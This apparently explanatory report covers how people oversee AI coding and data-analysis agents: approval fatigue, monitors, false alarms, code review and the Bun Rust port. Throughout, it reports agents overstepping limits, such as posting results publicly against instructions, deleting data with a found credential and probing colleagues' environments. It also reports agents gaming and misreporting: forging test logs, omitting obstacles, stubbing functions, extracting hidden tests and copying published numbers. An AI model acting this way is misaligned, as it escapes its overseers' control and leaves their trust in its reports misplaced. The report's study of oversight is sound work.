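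People seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65%), changed more than they had asked (51%) or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

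Watching a run seems to help with errors that develop over minutes, such as an overcomplicated design, but it is little use against faster ones. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a user who is still reading the agent's previous message to stop the command.

Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

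| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent's questions take little of the user's attention, because it asks when it has found a reason to. But it won't ask if it has no doubts. PocketOS's agent, for example, needed a credential and used one it found instead of asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as a planning mode may account for some of the pauses.

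### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic concludes from this study that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather policymakers ask whether people are in a position to notice trouble and step in. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on attention supports its conclusion. Approving 2,000 actions would take about nine hours at 16 seconds each, the median for an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Most of those decisions would come after the point at which Anthropic's testers had largely stopped noticing.

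The argument is much weaker for irreversible harm. The ability to intervene helps only if there is time to use it, and interrupting the agent's next turn can't recall a payment or an email. Irreversible actions are also rare. At the 0.8% rate given earlier, a run of 2,000 actions contains about 16. At 33 seconds each, with a prompt that sets out the consequences, approving them all takes about nine minutes.

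A short list won't make people attentive by itself, since even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The prompt should also set out what will happen and what the user originally ruled out. People push back more often when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, against 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

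Anthropic's findings also come mostly from software, where people can test a result before they release it. In fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, the company expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower or to take a different form.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described its staff's first use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored the internal use, but the model still failed in ways that had not appeared in the company's tests.

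One incident occurred during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments made during training. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them as a public pull request on GitHub, getting round restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

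OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The pull request made a useful idea public, but closing it would have been just as ineffective if it had exposed a customer's data.

The model seems to have treated text it found while working as an instruction, much as in a prompt injection, except that no one had planted the text. It may also have forgotten the Slack rule during the run, but the company doesn't say this was the cause.

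A check on the pull request alone could easily have let it through. Contest entrants are supposed to submit results that way, and it was wrong only because of something the user had said earlier. OpenAI describes another case, in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

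Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with an ordinary office task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is unremarkable. A check that evaluates each action separately will pass any sequence of individually acceptable actions. To catch the problem here, the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from and what the user ruled out at the start.

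Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which others, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent's share of unsafe outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. In the longest chains, where a violation depended on several linked steps, the volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests, whether they had the plain log or the version that spelled out the consequence.

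OpenAI paused internal use of its model and made four changes. It turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by training it to remember instructions. It added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the run and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

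To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It notes that a replayed run may not go wrong in the same way, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without an incident may therefore provide no evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI gives no numbers, and past failures are a poor guide to new kinds of failure.

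Its use of "low severity" is also questionable, because two of the missed cases were minor largely by luck. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into computing environments belonging to other employees, and failed. In the other, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

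In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, and without a log nobody can review a run as a whole. Developers who keep a log must also decide how often to read it. If they read it every two hours, an error is on average an hour old before anyone looks for it, and the agent may have done a good deal of work that depends on it.

### The cost of false alarms

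Any monitor that can stop a run will sometimes stop it for nothing. Suppose it checks each action and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. For a run of 2,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless:

2,000 × 0.1% = 2 needless stops per run

A team with 50 such runs a day would have 100 needless stops. Only about one run in seven would finish without any. A run that stops at two in the morning may wait until somebody comes to work. If each stop takes five minutes to examine, the team would spend more than eight hours a day on them, which is a full-time job for one person.

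False alarms may do more harm by reducing attention than by taking up time. If one real problem a day occurs among the 50 runs and the monitor catches it, 100 of the 101 alarms are false. A person who has found nothing wrong in the last 99 will expect nothing in the next, and will soon be in the same position as the testers after their fiftieth prompt. Singh argues in *The Oversight Fallacy* that organisations should not leave oversight to individual users, but must design it into their systems and give people the training and authority to pause an agent's work.

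One remedy is to let the agent recover from a false alarm without human help. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, a run of 2,000 actions would have eight false blocks, and the team would have 400 a day, but most would require only a retry. The harness escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. That limit suits ordinary sessions better than very long ones, because a run of 5,000 harmless actions would have about 20 false blocks and could stop for that reason alone.

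Judging whole runs instead of single actions also reduces the number of false alarms. A monitor that judged each run once could wrongly flag 4% of good runs and still raise only two false alarms a day across the team. Its verdict would come too late to prevent some harm, so irreversible actions would still need their own check.

A company can also have software check the alarms before a person does, as Anthropic does with the transcripts its internal monitors flag. This leaves people a manageable number to review, but if the software dismisses a real problem, nobody sees it. Reading a random sample of the dismissed cases would show how often this happens, but reviewers would have to read many harmless ones.

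## Checking code that an agent has written

Someone has to check the code even when a run goes smoothly, and agents can write code much faster than one person can read it. The 16 agents that wrote the C compiler together produced about 7,000 lines a day. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, would need about 23 hours to read one day's output. Companies that rely on agents therefore have to choose which code people will read and how to check the rest.

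### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company sells business software and sets no limit on what its engineers spend on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

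The company met the target in the tenth month, but AI use explains only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and put the gain from AI use at about 1.5 times. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. They don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

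The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
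| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The change is larger than these percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also grew substantially. By a rough calculation, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds, so people were carefully reviewing more pull requests than before but still falling behind.

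Other organisations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request. Agents may have written some of the code that showed no trace of AI.

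### What merge and revert rates can show

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as AI use grew. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Both measures should have risen if agents had suddenly begun to add many obvious faults to the code, so He and colleagues reasonably take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

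The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that quality held up. A merge rate shows how often code gets past review, and review had become more lenient and more automated. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to one change and undo that change instead of patching it. Because volume tripled, a steady share of reverts also means three times as many of them. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. None of these measures covers outages, undiscovered faults, or how hard the code will be to change in two years.

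Another way to judge the extra code is by how much of it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. It found that with autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total usage did not increase. Total usage may be too strict a test, because people have limited time for apps, however good they become.

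Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. In the formula that economists commonly use with this measure, and with equal weights for illustration:

output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

A and H are the amounts of AI and human effort, each starting at 1. If H stays at 1, output can rise by at most 26%, however large A becomes. A company in this position gains more from making review faster than from running more agents.

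### Comparing the agent's report with the record

The easiest check is to compare the agent's closing report with the record of its actions. The model writes the report, while the harness saves each command and its output during the run, so the record is better evidence when the two differ. If the agent reports that all tests pass, the record should contain a full test run after the last edit, with no tests skipped. This check takes a person a few minutes, and software can do most of it.

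Agents' reports need this check because some are wrong, like the forged test logs among Al Hasan and Biswas's cases. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this reason. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes misreported its actions.

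OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the models, known as a system card, as finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The quoted finding doesn't give the size of the increase, so users can't tell from it how many reports to distrust.

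An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because the report contains no statement about it to check. Suppose the online shop's agent reports that it has converted the orders from 2022, but leaves out that it skipped 40 that would not load. The developer would find this only by searching the record for errors, skipped items and repeated attempts.

She can also ask the agent for a better report. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to state its assumptions and write its final answer for someone who has not followed the work. A list of assumptions gives her something specific to check, though a model that leaves obstacles out of its report may leave out assumptions too.

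### Rerunning the tests and adding new ones

The developer should run the tests herself, on a fresh copy of the code in a new container. In the agent's own environment, the code may work only because of a library the agent installed, a setting it changed or a file left over from an earlier attempt. She should also restore the tests to how they were before the agent started. If the agent edited, deleted or disabled any of them, she needs to read those changes, since they may be legitimate corrections or the only reason the tests passed. A clean run takes little except computing time, but if some tests fail at random, she will end up looking for faults that aren't there.

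Next, she can run tests that the agent has not seen. For the tax bug, she could try an order delivered abroad, an order with no billing address and a refund. The new code should pass if the agent repaired the calculation, but probably won't if the agent wrote special code for the three failing examples. She can also run last month's orders through the old and new versions and compare the results, which should differ only for orders with a separate delivery address.

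Unseen tests have to be kept where the agent can't reach them, because it may extract them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with hidden material in METR's evaluation. They also become less useful once someone tells the agent which one failed, since it can then write code for that case alone. Writing good tests takes a person's time. A second agent can save that time by writing them from the task description, but it may misread the description in the same way as the first.

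### How passing tests mislead

Companies often train coding models by rewarding them when tests pass, so a model gets the same reward for getting round a test as for fixing the program. Reward hacking in code is usually simple, such as changing a test to expect the wrong answer, returning a fixed value that passes the test, or catching an error and hiding it. In a chat, a person would see the odd line before using the code, but after a long run it may be in one of hundreds of edited files while the agent reports that the tests pass. METR caught Sol cheating on benchmark tasks, but that doesn't show how often agents cheat in a company's everyday work.

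Code can also pass tests legitimately and still be unfit to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models. They used GitHub's normal review pages and did not know whether a model or a person had written each change. The pull requests addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real bug reports and scores each fix with the project's own tests.

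The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' reviews than when based on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

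The models were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and none of the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and METR does not claim that they could never satisfy a maintainer. But the maintainers made the task easier by agreeing to overlook missing tests, and the fixes were small, averaging 17 lines in the human versions. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra "writes cleaner code".

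Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems. It is still worth checking a failing test before sending the agent back to work, because pressure to pass a faulty test can lead the agent to cheat.

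### Reading the risky parts and sampling the rest

Reading code takes the most time of any check, so it should start where a fault would do the most damage. At the online shop, a person should read every edited test and all the code that handles payments, customer data, passwords or deletion, whatever the test results. The developer can sample the rest, as long as they understand that a sample guarantees little.

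Suppose an agent makes 500 changes and 2% of them, or ten, are faulty. If the developer reads 50 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty change is:

1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × … × 441/491) ≈ 65%

On average she finds one fault and leaves nine unread, assuming she recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding any falls to about 40%. She would have to read about 130 changes to have a 95% chance of including at least one fault in her sample.

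A sample with no faults is not very reassuring. If 28 of 500 changes were faulty, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about one time in 20. Sampling is more useful for detecting a bad batch than for removing individual faults. If five of the 50 are faulty, about 10% of the batch probably is, and it makes more sense to correct the instructions and run the job again than to repair only those five.

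The reviewer can find far more faults with the same effort by concentrating on risky code. Suppose 40 of the changes touch payments and contain five of the ten faults. Reading those 40 and ten of the others finds about five faults, while reading 50 chosen at random finds about one. This works only if she has guessed correctly which changes are risky, so she still reads a few of the others.

### The Bun port

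The largest public test of these methods is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. The account is self-reported, and Sumner has ties to both the software and the model. He created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

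Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun in Rust would have taken three engineers about a year, which is why the team had never planned to do it.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, and had it write the results into a guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set them to work on all 1,448. They soon interfered with one another, because some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unsaved work. He banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code.

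He ran about 50 workflows, automated loops that gave tasks to as many as 64 agents at once. In each loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days.

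None of that code worked at first. Once the agents had untangled the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents, told to get everything to compile, replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. This met the literal request without doing the work, much like altering a test to make it pass. The agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours.

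The agents then worked through Bun's tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Before merging it, he confirmed that the tests were really running and that the agents had not skipped any. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

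The merge added about a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read them, nearly two working years. Sumner read many of them beside the originals and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, but most of his confidence had to come from the tests, the old code and the compiler. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Reviewers could also compare almost every line with old code that was known to be correct, and the Rust compiler caught whole classes of error. The C compiler also had a reference to check against, but few new products do.

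By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also updated a list of files. Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the update happened only in the developers' version. Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent had left in place and labelled as temporary in a comment. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit. A search for words such as "temporary" or "stand-in" might have found it.

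Nineteen faults in half a million lines is a low count, but it includes only those that somebody noticed in less than two months. The team also ran 11 rounds of automated security review, whose findings Sumner does not count. It fed Bun's parsers random input 100 billion times and made about 15 fixes as a result, some of which may concern faults already in the Zig code. The next version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig version.

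Sumner treated merging and releasing as separate steps, and on 8 July the new version was still available only as a preview. But Claude Code had been using it since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed part of this when he searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

### How far to trust automated review

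Bun's reviewing agents caught serious faults before the merge, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. They missed the 19 faults that people found later, even though two agents had examined every change.

Anthropic says that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. This result is useful because those bugs had got past the company's existing checks. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, using bugs it already knew about. The figure by itself doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, or whether a busy engineer would have acted on a correct warning.

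A second automated reviewer helps only if it catches bugs that the first one misses. If each reviewer independently catches a third of the bugs, the two together catch about 56%. If they are copies of one model and miss the same bugs, the figure could stay close to a third. Using another company's model, or asking each reviewer a different question, should make their mistakes less alike, but it also produces more warnings to read.

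At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review partly replaced human review, and late in the study the company began letting software approve some changes by itself. Anthropic's figure supports using an automated reviewer on every change, since it is cheap and finds some faults that people miss, but does not justify removing human reviewers from changes to payments or customer data.

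### Maintaining code that nobody on the team wrote

Reviewing code also teaches people how their software works, and an automated reviewer can't do that learning for them. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests approved without comment held steady at about half, while the share with a written comment fell to a fifth. Someone who approves a change without comment may have understood it fully, but the record doesn't show whether they did. If the code fails a year later, the team may have nobody who can explain it.

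Research is mixed on whether code written with AI is harder to maintain. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that AI-generated code introduces shortcuts that someone must fix later, that people rewrite agents' code more often, and that using AI weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of responsibility for it. Other work they cite found that a shrinking group of experienced reviewers was doing more of the maintenance. But Borg and colleagues found no loss of maintainability in a controlled experiment where developers extended code that others had written with AI assistants. The people who wrote that code worked alongside their assistants, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote unsupervised.

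Sumner reduced this problem by having the agents copy the old structure closely, even where a Rust programmer would have written something different, so the team could navigate the new code from the start. This made the program less natural Rust, with about 4% of its code in sections where the compiler's memory checks are relaxed. The team now has to clean it up gradually.

New software has no familiar structure to copy, so a team can ask whoever merges an important change to explain, without the agent's help, what it does and how it could fail. This leaves less time to merge other changes, so it is best kept for code that the team would need to repair quickly. If the person can't explain the change, the team can ask the agent for a simpler version before anything else depends on it.

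## Checking research and data analysis done by agents

Every check on code relies on something that shows what the program should do, such as a test, an older version or a compiler. A data analysis often has no such reference. When the owner of the online shop asks whether free delivery makes customers spend more, nobody knows the answer yet. If the agent filters out the wrong customers, its program still runs and prints a number, which may look as plausible as the right one. If a chatbot had suggested a formula, the user would probably apply it to her own spreadsheet and see the rows. When an agent loads, cleans and summarises the data itself, she may read only its final paragraph.

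*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives everyday examples of silent errors. An agent may report total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, or select patients by the date of a visit when the question is about the date of diagnosis. It may also write that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts silent failures by DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that checks its own plans as it goes. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 benchmark tasks. In 405 of those failures (70%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any problem. One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. DS-STAR instead paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. It ran only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so other agents may fail less often.

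Yan and colleagues also built a remedy, software that records each step of an analysis and checks it against the data. For example, if a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects a filter for "United States". In their own test, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Mistakes in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but mistakes in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. It is much easier for software to detect that a step has turned five rows into 25 than to detect that the analysis covers the wrong customers.

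### One question about free delivery, four answers

Suppose the shop offers free delivery for four weeks to 1,000 customers chosen at random, and not to another 1,000. Without the offer, 200 customers place one order each, worth $10,000 in total. With the offer, 250 customers place one order each, worth $10,500 in total. The group with the offer also has one more order, with a recorded value of 9,999, which the shop's old software used to mean "unknown". The owner asks an agent whether the offer raised spending.

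| What the agent does | Average without the offer | Average with the offer | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the unknown order and averages over all customers | $10.00 | $10.50 | +5% |
| Treats 9,999 as a real amount | $10.00 | $20.50 | +105% |
| Drops customers who bought nothing | $50.00 | $42.00 | −16% |
| Averages over all customers and subtracts refunds | $9.70 | $9.00 | −7% |

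In the raw data, a single placeholder makes the offer seem to double spending. Cleaning the data can introduce another error. Customers who bought nothing have an empty cell for spending, so the routine step of deleting incomplete rows removes them. Without them, the data can't show whether the offer attracted new orders, and the sign of the result is reversed. The refunds ($300 without the offer and $1,500 with it) are in a separate table, so an agent that never opens that table won't notice that they are missing from its analysis. The last row is the right one if the owner wants to know how much money the shop keeps.

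An agent can also use the wrong statistical model. It might treat each customer's four weeks as four separate observations, which turns 2,000 customers into 8,000 data points. If people behave much the same from week to week, the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, will be about half what it should be. A difference of one standard error will then look like a difference of two. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the offer had no effect, falls from 0.32 to just under 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant.

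Finally, the agent writes that free delivery raised spending by 5%. That figure matches the agent's calculation, and nothing in the sentence would lead the owner to ask about refunds.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tried to reproduce a published survey analysis in which the income column used 999,996 to mean "no answer". Neither the original paper nor its supplement explained how to treat that value. Agents had to guess at this and three other undocumented choices, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs.

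### Twenty tries at the 5% level

An agent that is unhappy with its first result can try another analysis. At the 5% level, a test for an effect that does not exist will still find one 5% of the time. For n independent tests:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^n

If an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%. A person might need several days for 20 analyses, while an agent can run them in minutes. Suppose an agent tests whether free delivery works in 20 groups of a shop's customers and reports only that it works for those under 30 (p = 0.03). The shop's owner cannot distinguish this from the result of a single planned test.

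Twenty versions of one analysis overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is usually below the 64% for independent tests, though still above 5%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.25%, 20 independent tests produce at least one false positive just under 5% of the time. This correction makes real effects harder to detect, and it works only if somebody knows how many tests the agent ran. An agent can leave tests out of the count without being dishonest, because each new attempt can look like a sensible correction of the last.

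### The same data, given to thousands of agents

Different people also get different answers from the same data. When 29 teams of researchers tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents the referee data and two other datasets, one from an experiment on AI-assisted programming and one from American election surveys. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but let the agents decide how to clean the data and which variables and statistical model to use. Four models produced 4,946 complete analyses.

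The agents reached conflicting conclusions on all three datasets. In the survey data on television news and political views, even the direction of the estimated effect varied among analyses that had passed an audit.

The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and strongly encouraging others to search for an analysis that supported it. Between these two extremes, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that belief had a stronger effect. In four fields from political science to biology, agents playing analysts with opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. It is safest to give an agent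 the question without revealing the hoped-for answer.

An AI auditor read the full record of each of Bertran and colleagues' runs and passed 67% of them. The others had invented results, estimated the wrong quantity, omitted the uncertainty or had similar failures. The auditor rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the strongest encouragement. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but did not close the gap between instructions. The rejection rates are at best a rough guide to current agents, because the auditor was a language model and the analysts were models from 2025. The spread among accepted analyses is less likely to disappear with better models, since skilled human teams show it too.

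*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models also gave different results when they repeated one task with identical instructions and settings. The study used a single dataset and did not let the models run and correct their code, but it supports the easy precaution of running an important analysis several times with models from at least two companies. If the answers disagree, the result depends on choices the owner of the analysis has not yet made. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

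### Reproducing published analyses

One way to check agents' data analysis is to have them reproduce published results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks, such as recovering a particular coefficient. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Much of Codex's trouble came from missing software and file paths that worked only on the original authors' computers. The researchers had left out results they could not reproduce themselves, so these rates would probably be lower on data and code that had not been screened this way.

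Ten of the tasks were impossible because the data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. Without the published paper, both agents did so every time. When they also had the paper, Claude Code got 11 of 30 answers wrong over three runs of the ten tasks (63% accuracy), and Codex got three wrong (90%). In those cases, they tended to copy the number printed in the paper as if they had reproduced it.

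Alizadeh and colleagues then asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the paper's. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell further, to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than when it had the paper without this request. Its accuracy therefore seems to have suffered from seeing the answer, not from being asked to match it. With only ten impossible tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

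*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 48 papers from the original data and a description of the methods, without seeing the code or the results. In early versions of the test, the agents could see the results and often copied them, so the researchers blanked out every number and checked the agents' programs for typed-in answers. The three best agents got the sign right for about 85% to 91% of coefficients. For the best agent overall, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original study's margin of error.

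A wrong sign can reverse a conclusion, so an error rate of roughly one in ten is still high for unchecked work. But most of the errors came from papers that did not fully describe their methods. The language model that traced the errors may have misjudged some, but the finding is consistent with the problem with the income code. It suggests that a second agent can check a write-up as well as a calculation, because when the agent cannot reproduce a result from the description alone, the description has often left out a choice.

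### Reporting results that have failed a check

An agent may report a wrong number even after a warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tools that return a well-formed but wrong result with a success status code. The agent still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs where a consistency check failed and the harness warned it. A second model acting as judge did no better, as the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged.

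The study's remedy is to have the harness make the decision instead of the model. The harness checks every result, repeats a failed check once and withholds the result if the check fails again. When a quarter of cases had faults, agents under this rule answered 67% of tasks and left the rest unanswered. Of their answers, 3.3% were wrong, compared with about 25% without any guard. For the shop, a missing answer is usually better than a confident wrong one, as long as somebody has time to look into the unanswered tasks.

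Such checks need a rule that the right answer must satisfy. For example, regional sales should add up to the national total, and a customer's refunds should not exceed what the customer paid. No such rule can settle whether a research question was worth asking or whether the evidence answers it.

### Two research questions and two rejections

For open-ended research, the closest thing to a test is often a review by an expert who has worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data meets data unlike what it was built for. For each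 question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

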